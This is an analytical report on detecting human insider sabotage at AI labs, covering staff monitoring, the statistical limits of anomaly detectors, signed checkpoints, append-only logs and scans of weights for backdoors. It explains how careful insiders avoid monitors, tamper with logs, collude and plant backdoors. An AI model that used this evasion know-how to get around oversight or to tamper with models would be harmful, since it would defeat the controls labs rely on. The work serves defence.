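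An experiment makes the causal claim more plausible. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of Agency*, found that people who knew they were being monitored cheated more than people who weren't. They suggest that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated.

Other evidence shows that monitoring can reduce misconduct. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, apparently more because existing employees changed their behaviour than because dishonest ones left. But the software could recognise suspicious transactions fairly well. A detector at an AI lab may deter employees less, while causing the same resentment, if they doubt that it can recognise subtle sabotage.

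If monitoring made sabotage attempts 20% more common (an invented figure), it would have to stop about 17% of them in time to keep the number of successes unchanged. A detector for crude sabotage could probably do this, but one for harmful edits that staff make to their own code might not. Carnegie Mellon found that most of the saboteurs it studied were disgruntled, which is another reason to take resentment seriously.

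How a lab monitors its staff also matters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It too found more stress and no evidence of better performance, but workers had more positive attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Nearly all this research concerns performance monitoring, and staff who worry about the misuse of powerful AI may more readily accept a system that protects models than one that counts their keystrokes.

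### Wrongful suspicion

False alarms may affect some groups of staff more than others, even if the detector has no information about nationality, health or religion. Someone with family in Asia may log in at odd hours while visiting them. Someone returning from three months of medical leave has no recent activity to compare against. A blind engineer's screen reader may open files in a pattern that nobody else's software produces.

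*California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, from Engadget, mentions complaints by Meta employees that the company's AI tools disproportionately selected for layoffs people who had taken medical leave. The allegation concerns a different kind of tool, but a detector that compared people's activity with their own past activity could also single out those who had taken medical leave.

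To find such differences, a lab would have to compare false-positive rates between groups, which means linking alerts to sensitive personal data. Small groups are also hard to judge. At a 1% false-positive rate, a group of 30 people would trigger about 75 false alerts a year. If two people triggered most of those alerts, the lab couldn't easily tell whether the detector was unfair to the group or those two had unusual jobs.

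Some people will want to use nationality openly because they fear espionage. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported in 2025 that tighter security had come amid concern about xenophobia in technology companies, where many engineers are of Asian descent. Under federal and California law, OpenAI cannot keep people from working there because of their nationality, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, a New York Times article carried by the Star-Advertiser.

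Nationality would be a poor guide to who might commit sabotage. Suppose 300 of a lab's 3,000 staff come from one country and are each ten times as likely as other staff to commit sabotage, a deliberately extreme assumption. If the lab has one saboteur a year on average, the chance that any particular member of the group is that year's saboteur is about one in 570. Watching only the 300 would miss nearly half of the saboteurs and give hundreds of innocent people a grievance.

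The case of Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American hydrologist at the US National Weather Service, shows how much harm a mistaken suspicion can do. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 over her access to a government database about dams and her answers to investigators. They dropped the charges in 2015, but her agency still dismissed her, and the government did not settle with her until 2022. An AI lab has less power than a prosecutor, but it can cut off a researcher's access, take away a project and put a work visa at risk. Colleagues will also notice if someone is taken off a training run for a week, even if the lab later says nothing was wrong.

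An investigation that finds no sabotage may still uncover other misconduct. In a Lithuanian case that the European Court of Human Rights summarises, the authorities intercepted a prison governor's calls for a year and ended the investigation for lack of incriminating evidence, but the intercepted material still contributed to his dismissal in disciplinary proceedings. The Court accepted this, partly because of his position and the seriousness of the suspected acts. A lab could promise not to use security records to punish minor offences, such as running a personal errand during working hours, and lose almost none of its ability to detect sabotage.

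### Whistleblowers and leakers

An employee who thinks a lab is hiding a dangerous test result might open files from another team, copy some of them and contact a regulator. This activity looks much like theft but less like sabotage, because the employee reads and copies files without altering a model. A detector limited to changes in models, code and data would therefore flag few whistleblowers. But labs also want to stop theft, and will probably use one system to detect both theft and sabotage.

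OpenAI's reported use of ChatGPT to trace leaks to the press shows how easily a lab could search for a whistleblower. In 2024, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety. According to the Star-Advertiser, he had sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He said the company dismissed him for leaking other information and that the decision was politically motivated. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but it shows why employees might doubt that a lab would use its records of staff activity only against saboteurs.

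California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Act does not protect staff who give documents to a journalist, and an employee may not know in advance whether a disclosure qualifies for protection.

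These laws mostly restrict how employers use what they know about workers, and less often how they learn it. A May 2026 version of California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) would have barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer that workers were engaging in legally protected activity, but the signed version dropped that ban. SB 947 does forbid employers from using an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it. It is hard to prove that this was the reason for a punishment, because a lab that examines anyone's records closely enough will probably find some broken rule to cite instead.

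A lab can reduce the danger by keeping its reporting channel outside the monitoring system. This weakens detection very little, since the channel needs no access to checkpoints or code. The lab could also require someone outside the security team to approve any investigation of an employee who has recently raised a concern. The rule must not make that employee immune from investigation, or saboteurs could protect themselves by filing a complaint.

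### Safeguards and what they cost in detection

Replacing names with codes need not weaken the scoring, because a detector can compare account 4071 with its own past activity without knowing whose account it is. Privacy is harder to protect when an investigator needs the on-call roster or a chat message to explain an alert. Software can fetch some of this information without showing the name, but in a small team, a job description may be enough to identify someone. Suppose investigators can settle nine in ten alerts using masked records. At the lab with 7,500 false alerts a year, they would then see a name in about 750 of those cases.

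A lab can require two people to approve each unmasking, including one from outside the security team, such as a privacy lawyer. This makes it harder for a manager to look up a critic, but it also adds delay. If someone is deleting checkpoints, software could block the masked account from deleting more while the two people decide whether they need the name.

Short retention does the most harm if a lab applies it to all records, because some sabotage may surface only after a year or more. It would be better to keep records of changes to weights, data and code for years and delete browsing records and messages after a few weeks. The lab would lose some evidence of motive. It could also lose a message showing that a deletion was innocent, so after an alert it should keep related messages under seal until somebody resolves the case.

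Independent oversight is most valuable when the suspect is an executive or a member of the security team. An overseer who reports to the board could check who searched the records and why, and could receive alerts about senior managers directly. Detection might improve, since executives could no longer quietly close cases about themselves. The main drawbacks are the expense, slower decisions and one more person with access to sensitive records.

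In Germany, a company's works council, which represents its employees, has a legal say over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Labs elsewhere could consult staff voluntarily. Employees can point out harmless work that the detector would flag, which should reduce false alarms. However, they would also learn more about what the lab watches, and one of them might be a saboteur. The lab can limit that risk by keeping the thresholds and exact features secret, while still explaining which records it collects, who can read them and how to appeal.

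## Why a careful insider is hard to detect

Even if a lab keeps its thresholds secret, employees know roughly what their own work looks like in the records, because they create those records every day. A careful insider knows that the lab monitors activity, and so stays close to normal behaviour. The *Chimera* paper (2025) separates masqueraders, who use someone else's credentials, from traitors, who abuse their own. Unlike a masquerader, a traitor doesn't have to imitate another employee and can carry on with their usual job. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people can evade detectors they understand. How much a detector can still catch depends on how far the insider's activity differs from normal.

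### The limit on any detector

Suppose a detector sees only whether an engineer's day was quiet, average or busy. An innocent engineer has quiet days 50% of the time, average days 30% and busy days 20%. For a saboteur in the same job, the figures are 45%, 30% and 25%. A detector that flags every busy day has a recall of 25% and a false-positive rate of 20%. No other rule can produce a gap between the two rates larger than these five percentage points.

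Those five points are the total variation distance between the two patterns of activity. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two patterns give to the same event. An alarm is one such event, so every detector obeys the same limit:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The distance is 1 if the two patterns never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At 0, a detector flags saboteurs as often as it flags everyone else. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper about AI agents that improve themselves, applies the limit to monitoring software and stresses that the limit depends on what the monitor observes. Two very different activities can look identical in a log, and then no algorithm that has only the log can tell them apart.

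Small differences add up over many days. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence an average day of sabotage gives to a detector that knows both patterns:

d = Σ P₁(x) × ln(P₁(x) / P₀(x))

Here P₁(x) is the probability of a day of type x for the saboteur, and P₀(x) is the same probability for an innocent person. If the days are independent, n days give n × d. Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a cap on the distance:

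total variation distance ≤ √(nd / 2)

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same two inequalities to limit how well attacks on the privacy of training data can work. At a lab, an engineer might normally edit the data pipeline on 50% of her working days and, as a saboteur, edit it on 51%. If the detector uses only whether she made an edit each day, d is 0.0002. Over 100 days, nd is 0.02 and the cap is 0.1. If the lab accepts a 1% false-positive rate for the whole period, no detector can have a recall above 11%. Even a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 30 people every 100 working days at a lab with 3,000 staff.

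In practice, detectors usually catch far fewer saboteurs than the limit allows. The best possible detector in this example flags the people who made edits on the most days, and it would catch about 2% of such saboteurs. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) describes the same effect in a privacy problem where the distance was also capped at 0.1. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that cap limited recall to 10.1%, but the best test achieved only 0.22% to 0.24%. The paper offers a tighter bound for low false-positive rates, based on the chi-square divergence, another measure of difference. For our engineer, it lowers the limit from 11% to about 3%.

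These calculations overstate the detector's ability in assuming that it has exact models of both patterns. They may also understate its ability by treating days as independent. Real days are not, and ten odd days in a row may reveal more than the same ten days scattered over a year.

### What staying close to normal costs the insider

The same math limits what the insider can do. The table shows what happens if the engineer edits the pipeline more often, with the false-positive rate still at 1% for the 100 days.

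| Days with edits, on average | Highest recall that Pinsker's inequality allows | Recall of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 11% | 2% |
| 55 | 51% | 9% |
| 60 | No limit | 37% |
| 70 | No limit | 97% |

The insider is nearly undetectable if she makes one extra day's worth of edits, but almost certain to be flagged if she makes 20. Spreading the extra edits thinly doesn't solve this for her, because the evidence accumulates. She would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years, to make ten extra days' worth of edits within the 0.1 cap. She could get away with even fewer acts that innocent staff almost never perform, such as overwriting another team's finished checkpoint.

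But the restriction limits only the number and kind of her acts, not the harm each one does. If she edits the pipeline on her usual days in her usual way, and one of those edits silently drops the end of every long document, the distance in these records is zero, so she doesn't have to wait. A detector of events therefore slows sabotage that requires unusual activity but hardly affects sabotage that fits within the person's normal work.

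### What delay and deterrence are worth

Slowing an insider down is most useful when the target is short-lived. A training run may finish within months, so an insider who needs a year to tamper with it unnoticed would be too late. The delay also gives the lab more time to test the model, and the insider may leave or change teams in the meantime.

Research on fraud suggests that slow misconduct can go undetected for years. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) examined 80 fraud cases in American finance, 67 of them by insiders, in *Insider Threat Study*, which shares its title with the 2005 work on sabotage. The frauds went undetected for 32 months on average. A summary in Carnegie Mellon University's *Managing The Insider Threat* (2013) concludes that the criminals who went "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer.

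However, the damage did not grow in proportion to the time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, frauds that came to light within 32 months cost $382,750 on average, and longer ones cost $479,000, only about 25% more. Caution therefore probably reduced how much the slower criminals stole per month. The study covers only detected frauds, and losses from a long fraud have more time to add up whatever the method. Fraud is also a poor model for a backdoor, which the insider may need to plant only once.

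There is better evidence that monitoring deters people. In the restaurant study described earlier, five companies installed the theft-monitoring software at different times, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that had it with others that didn't yet. This comparison makes it much more likely that the software caused the fall in theft. But restaurant staff who steal may do so every week and risk getting caught each time, whereas someone who plans a single harmful edit takes that risk only once.

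Banerjee and Aarne think the severe legal consequences deter some insiders, but they know of no American court that has ruled on whether the main computer crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but an insider acting from grievance or ideology might believe the legal risk is small.

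Deterrence depends on how likely the insider thinks the detector is to catch them, which may be very different from its real recall. A detector that catches 2% of careful saboteurs could still deter someone who thinks it catches half. This is another reason to keep its test results confidential, though an employee who has watched the lab miss honest mistakes for months may guess that its recall is low. I know of no field study that measures how much monitoring deters sabotage.

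### Harm that the records don't separate from normal work

Whether a change is harmful often depends entirely on its content, and checking a sample of the content may not be enough. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) links the search for a backdoor to telling clean data from a mixture in which a small share is poisoned. The distance between the mixture and clean data cannot exceed that share. In Banerjee and Aarne's example of a five-trillion-weight model, the poisoned share was about three parts in a billion. An auditor reading a million randomly chosen tokens would have at most a 0.3% chance of seeing any poisoned text, and might not recognise it even if they did.

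Sabotage is also hard to detect when the insider has the authority to make decisions. Someone whose job is to decide which data to filter out, which experiments to trust and when to stop a run can make a harmful decision without exceeding any permission, and an investigator who asks who approved it may find that the suspect did. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Google's detector can't catch employees who misuse sensitive files relevant to their own work, so Google relies on other defences against them.

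When a baseline adapts to gradual misconduct, as in the earlier example of slowly rising checkpoint counts, the measured distance between the misconduct and the baseline also shrinks.

Gaps in coverage further reduce the chance of detection. Google's detector works best on documents and database tables, which have stable names. Its designers have not found a good way to represent typed commands, which researchers at AI labs use for much of their work. Banerjee and Aarne point out that insiders know where the monitoring gaps are. If a lab monitors nine of its ten computing clusters, an outside attacker who lands on one at random has a 90% chance of being monitored, but an employee who knows which cluster is unmonitored can choose that one.

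### People who control or escape the monitoring

The staff who run the monitoring system can change what it observes. They routinely adjust thresholds, exempt noisy accounts and repair broken log collectors, so a malicious exemption may look like maintenance. If one of them can remove records before the detector reads them, the remaining records could match normal activity exactly, and the detector would then flag sabotage no more often than it falsely flags normal work. A lab can have a separate team watch for missing logs and changed settings, but then it has to trust that team as well.

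Fraud cases suggest that trusted staff are a weak point. Dark Reading's *Watch The Watchers* reports that managers' frauds lasted nearly three years on average, compared with 18 months for other staff. Randy Trzeciak of Carnegie Mellon asked whether anyone was really watching the people who were supposed to watch for fraud. The averages don't show whether managers' frauds lasted longer because managers understood the controls, could approve their own transactions, or worked with people who didn't like to question them.

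Senior staff at an AI lab have all three advantages. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives may influence the internal reviews that should hold them to account, and cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as cases where concentrated power went unchecked. They worry most about periods when AI capabilities jump suddenly, because controlling a model would then be especially tempting. Even with better software, an analyst who sees a high score next to the chief technology officer's name may accept the first innocent explanation, because asking a second question could end the analyst's career.

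Several insiders acting together weaken defences that assume people act alone. If close colleagues conspire, their activity may look normal against a peer baseline, and Google's filter for shared events may remove it from the list. Requiring a second person's approval gives little protection if that person is part of the plan. Google's assumption that several people are much harder to corrupt than one is reasonable for unrelated individuals, but an intelligence service may use one recruited engineer to recruit another. Each additional conspirator is also another person who might reveal the plan, though.

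### Sommer and Paxson's argument and Google's reply

*Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, examined why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions despite years of research. It argued that the task suits machine learning badly because learning systems are best at recognising more of what they have already seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity. It has to treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if its model of normal activity is complete. This assumption is the "closed world" of the title.

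Sommer and Paxson also pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal traffic, the shortage of good test data, and a "semantic gap". By this they meant that a detector finds unusual activity, while the security team needs to know whether the activity is harmful. With insiders, this gap can lead a detector to flag a researcher's harmless new project because it is unusual and to miss a careful saboteur's edit because it looks ordinary.

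Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning to choose a narrow, clearly defined threat and to understand why a detector works before trusting it. When the paper won an award ten years later, Sommer said the challenges "remain largely the same today", according to a press release from Corelight (2020), the network security company he and Paxson helped to found.

Google's detector is the best practical evidence that insiders can be detected. Kantchelian and colleagues tested it with 15 employees who spent two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal area of work. One of the four search topics was AI research, including source code and model weights. At a company with more than 100,000 employees, investigators auditing ten people a day would have found three or four of the 15. Google also says the system uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected within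 weeks of its launch.

These results show that anomaly detection can produce a manageable number of alerts at a very large company, but they provide much less evidence about how well it detects careful insiders. The volunteers were told to stray from their usual work, which is what the detector is designed to flag, and it still missed 11 or 12 of them. The volunteers could work together in groups of up to four, but the results don't show how the detector would handle colleagues who conspired within their own project.

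Kantchelian and colleagues suggest that trying to evade their system may make an attacker easier to catch with Google's simpler rules. That is plausible if evasion requires extra, unusual actions, but an insider who can carry out sabotage through their normal work doesn't need to take any.

### Whether models that read content can do better

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) is more optimistic about insider detection, which it describes as held back largely by labour. Analysts have to tune a model of each user's behaviour, review flagged events quickly and start again at every new company. AI agents that read user activity, learn what each role normally does and explain their suspicions could make detection routine across whole organisations. They would reduce cost and save time, but they would not raise the limit on recall, because they would be scoring the same records.

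Reading the content of changes can increase the distance, because it gives the detector new information. Two forty-line edits, one correct and one that drops text, may produce identical event counts, so the distance between them is zero if the detector sees only those counts. It could be close to 1 once a language model reads the code. Kausar and colleagues, whose detector also uses emails, count a hijacked account as an insider if nobody can distinguish it from its owner in the logs. No detector could find such an account from those logs alone.

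The optimists are right that reading content removes one mathematical obstacle, but this helps only if a model can use the extra information. It might detect a coding fault that a careful engineer would spot, but probably not poisoned data that looks innocent even to a reader who knows the attack.

A lab could test whether reading the content of changes helps detect sabotage. Trusted engineers would write a harmless and a harmful version of each change, matched for file, length, description and submission time. A detector that used only event records could not distinguish the versions, so any success would have to come from reading them. If a model that read the changes flagged 60 of 100 harmful versions and 5 of 100 harmless ones, the difference of 55 percentage points would be a rough estimate of how much reading improves detection.

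The lab should also test the model on honest mistakes that do as much damage as the sabotage. If the model flags both equally often, it can't tell them apart, but its flags still let the lab fix the faults before training.

Estimating the false-positive rate takes far more than 100 harmless changes. Even with no false alarms on 3,000 harmless changes, the lab could be only about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. Public datasets would be little help because, according to *Chimera*, existing logs lack information about meaning. The harmful changes should also come from people trying hard to fool the model. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. Those companies could write changes that the lab's own engineers would not have thought of.

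## Controls that force sabotage to leave a trace

A detector can barely tell a careful saboteur from an honest colleague when both do the same job in the same way. A lab can make sabotage easier to detect by limiting what staff can do alone or without leaving a trace. If nobody can change training code without a colleague's approval, or rewrite a finished checkpoint without breaking a tamper-evident seal, a saboteur has to do something that honest staff almost never do. Most of these controls come from ordinary software security.

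### Narrow access rights

Suppose all 3,000 staff at a lab can write to the store that holds the main model's checkpoints, though only 12 need to. When one of the other 2,988 writes to it, the write succeeds, and a detector has to estimate how unusual it was. If the lab removes write access from those 2,988, the same attempt fails and the store logs a refusal. A fixed rule can flag refusals without a baseline of normal activity. Some refusals will have innocent causes, such as an old script that still points to the wrong folder, and coding agents that try another route when a command fails could cause many more.

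Anyone who later needs access can request it for a week and give a reason. Most logs don't record reasons, so these requests let investigators compare a person's stated reason with what they then did. The activity of the 12 people who keep permanent access looks as routine as before, but a lab can watch 12 people far more closely than 3,000.

OpenAI has been tightening access that many of its staff considered too broad. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the company used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, in addition to its widely readable code repository. OpenAI and one of the report's sources say it has since restricted access to sensitive work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it. In August 2026, according to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers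 to work on security infrastructure.

Reading other teams' code matters more for theft than for sabotage. A less prominent complaint in the same report is more relevant to sabotage. Three people said employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models, and that the company did not always test those changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

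### Two-person approval

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of security recommendations from an industry body of AI companies, uses the term "quorum-based access" for a control that requires two or more administrators to cooperate on a security-critical task. Banerjee and Aarne want this kind of approval for changing datasets and data filters and for deploying a new model. A lab could also require it for changes to training code and for any write to a finished checkpoint.

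The approval must apply to the exact change that the reviewer read. If the author edits anything afterwards, the system should cancel the approval and require a new one. Software should also pick the reviewer at random, because an insider who can choose the reviewer can send every harmful change to an accomplice. If one of eight qualified colleagues is the accomplice, random selection gives the change to an honest engineer seven times out of eight.

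The reviewing engineer may still miss the fault, especially when many changes are waiting for review. But the review also makes the author explain the change, and the system keeps the explanation. If the code that drops the end of every long document came with a note about faster loading, an investigator would have some evidence of intent, which the forty lines of code alone don't provide.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

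A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist forgery. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A hash stored next to the checkpoint gives little protection, because someone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. A signing service uses a secret key to sign a record that contains the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. If each record also includes the hash of the checkpoint that training started from, the signed records form a chain from the first checkpoint to the released model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records that also list the data sources, settings and test results. For training data, they suggest write-once storage, copies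 in several locations, and regular re-hashing.

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. One way to enforce this is to give each entry a hash that depends on everything before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the value stored with entry n. If someone rewrites entry 500, the correct values of h₅₀₀ and all later hashes change. An administrator with full control of the log could recompute them all, but the newest value would no longer match the copy that a separate team had already taken. The check therefore works only if a separate team keeps copies that the log's administrators cannot reach.

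This partly addresses the concern about staff who run the monitoring system. They can still exempt an account from alerts, but they can't later erase the log entry recording the exemption. The chain doesn't prove that an entry is true, or that the software logged everything.

### A checkpoint altered between two training stages

Suppose a pre-training job saves its final checkpoint at six on a Friday evening, and post-training is due to start from that file at nine on Monday morning. Over the weekend, somebody replaces the file with a copy whose weights contain a backdoor.

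Without a signed hash, the post-training job loads whatever file it finds. The model performs as well as expected, so nobody has a reason to check the storage log, which records the weekend write. An anomaly detector may have flagged the write if the account had never used that store before, but the alert would be one of about thirty that day. If the account's owner often moved checkpoints at weekends, there would probably be no alert. By Tuesday, post-training has changed the weights again, so a simple comparison with Friday's file no longer shows anything strange.

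With a signed hash, the training job sends a record of the checkpoint's hash to the signing service on Friday to be signed. On Monday the post-training job hashes the file, detects that the result doesn't match the signed record, and stops before any training begins. If the insider had also replaced the record, the signature check would fail instead. The alert should go to the security team and the run's owner, not only to whoever launched the job, since that person might be responsible. The lab then restores a backup that matches the signed hash and loses a few hours.

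The failed check shows that the file changed within a 63-hour period. It doesn't show who changed it, exactly when, or whether the cause was sabotage, a careless repair or a faulty disk. Investigators need the activity logs to answer those questions, and an anomaly detector can help them decide which accounts to examine first.

The detector is also far more useful at this point because the base rate is now higher. In the earlier example of a lab with 3,000 staff, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate had a precision of about 0.2%. Suppose that 40 accounts were active in the checkpoint store that weekend, and that half of all such mismatches are sabotage by one of those accounts (both figures are invented). Each account then has a one in 80 chance of being the saboteur's, and the detector's precision rises to about 50%. If only one mismatch in ten is sabotage, precision is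 still about 17%. Forty accounts are also few enough for investigators to read every relevant record by hand, which they should do if the detector flags nobody.

Hashing the file more often would narrow the period. At ten gigabytes a second, reading a ten-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes, so a lab could check its few most important checkpoints every hour.

These controls don't help if the weights were already compromised when the service signed them. If an insider had poisoned the pre-training data to plant a backdoor, the service would still give the resulting model a valid signature.

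### Signing at Anthropic

In its update of October 19, 2026, Anthropic said it had rolled out signing on all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models process inside the company. It said it had also built a prototype, running on its production systems, to check that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic was concerned about an attacker who modifies a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attacker's goals.

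Anthropic says the signing has already caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is a good sign, because it means the check runs on real traffic and can detect a rare fault. But it is only one case, and Anthropic has given no figures for missed faults or false alarms. Anthropic also doesn't mention signing checkpoints between training stages in the update, so it is unclear whether it could detect the weekend change in the example.

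### Searching the weights for tampering

When a lab has no trusted hash, it can examine the weights. Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, could give an AI agent a backdoor that normal testing missed. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents built on the most capable models can identify such edits.

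Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the software company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's post gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* also quotes his warning that a scanner that catches experimental edits may still fail against an attacker who designs around it.

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports error rates from a test of two AI models on 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. The models examined one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours for each and no original to compare it with. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the edited checkpoints and one clean one. It reached no decision on the rest, so it cleared none of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 64 edited checkpoints and two clean ones. It cleared 96 clean checkpoints, but it also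 cleared 47 edited ones. A simpler statistical classifier, tested on a smaller set, caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones.

These results partly answer Kirkwood's first objection, but not his second. All the edited checkpoints were made from three base models using one family of edits, and nobody had tried to hide the edits from these auditors. The low base rate is a problem here too. If a lab scanned 1,000 checkpoints a year and one had been tampered with, the classifier would raise nearly 100 false alarms at the false-positive rate found in the test.

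Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, says that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft advises users to check each version of a model against the one it was supposedly built from, both before first use and at every update. Edits of this kind make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary further training spreads its changes across many weights. A lab could make the same comparison before and after each stage of its own training, but it would probably miss a backdoor from poisoned data, which the model would have learned through normal training.

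Microsoft is also working on cryptographic signatures and automated weight analysis for Foundry, its platform for AI models, according to iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. *Lazare, veni foras* says that signatures establish who signed a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is safe.

### Repeat runs and planted tests

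If a lab has recorded the code, data, settings and starting checkpoint for part of a training run, it can run that part again and compare the results. Repeating everything would double the cost, but a lab could repeat a random sample. Suppose it divides a run into many equal segments and someone has tampered with a share m of them. If the lab repeats k segments at random, its chance of repeating at least one bad segment is about:

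1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

With 1,000 segments, repeating ten adds about 1% to the computing bill. The lab has a 40% chance of repeating at least one segment that someone interfered with if they interfered with 50, but only a 1% chance if they interfered with one.

Comparing the two runs is simple only if the same inputs always give the same weights, and they normally don't. Banerjee and Aarne consider repeatable training that outsiders can audit a promising direction, but say it needs more research. Until then, a lab would have to accept small differences between the two runs, and small tampering could fall within that margin.

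An exact repeat reproduces any harm in the recorded code or data. The faulty code for long documents, for example, would drop the same text again. To catch that, a second team would have to write its own version. This is realistic for the small experiments that labs use to decide how to train the next model. Most differences between the two versions' results would come from accidental bugs, which the lab would want to find anyway.

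Data filters take less effort to test. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples known to be harmful, which a working filter should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have weakened the filter, even if the code change that did it looked routine. A filter can pass this test and still miss kinds of harmful text that nobody thought to plant.

### What guidance asks of labs

A Frontier Model Forum brief gives five recommendations on insiders: limit access and require a quorum, so that one person can do less harm; keep accurate records of permissions and access; monitor behaviour for anomalies; label sensitive information; and train staff to hold each other accountable. The Forum doesn't say how well monitoring should work. The brief draws on member companies' published practices and discussions with their security experts, so it reflects what the industry already accepts.

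Banerjee and Aarne give staff monitoring less space. They want stronger insider threat programmes but say little about what these should contain. Most of their proposals protect the data, filters and weights directly, and the real-time monitoring they describe in detail covers AI models in use. They also want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary security frameworks for AI, and they propose a centre where labs and national security agencies could share threat information. Such a centre might reveal some of the sabotage cases that companies now keep to themselves.

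The best-known guidance on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. It covers theft and misuse. Banerjee and Aarne say it provides a threat model and a framework for defence, but that no equivalent exists for integrity, the protection of models against secret changes. They call for guidance that maps the threats to integrity, defines security levels and gives concrete advice. Limiting who can reach the weights helps against both theft and sabotage, but a lab could prevent every theft and still miss an altered checkpoint.

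Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal relies much more on monitoring than the Forum or Banerjee and Aarne do. That may suit a company whose AI can read far more records than human analysts can. Monitoring would still work better with signed checkpoints and narrow access, which would give the AI clearer events to look for.

### The cost to research

The main objection to these controls is that they slow research down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures greatly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. Splitting a data filter among separate teams, for instance, makes it harder for one insider to understand the whole filter. But it could also make the filter worse, and it concentrates power in the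 few people who know how everything fits together.

Hashing, signing and logging run automatically and take almost none of a researcher's time, but approval by a second person takes a lot. If a lab made 5,000 changes a day to important code, data and settings, and each review took ten minutes, it would need about 100 full-time reviewers. Reviewers with that many changes to approve would probably stop reading them. If the lab required approval for only the 100 most sensitive changes a day, two people could do the work.

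Isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside, are a more extreme control. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, and planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolation soon. It has not published the measurements, which other labs would need to judge the productivity objection properly.

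In the meantime, a lab can sign every checkpoint and keep two-person approval for its main training run and the data that goes into it. Most research, including many of the small experiments that shape the next model, would remain outside the strictest controls. For that work, the lab would still depend mainly on its logs and detectors.
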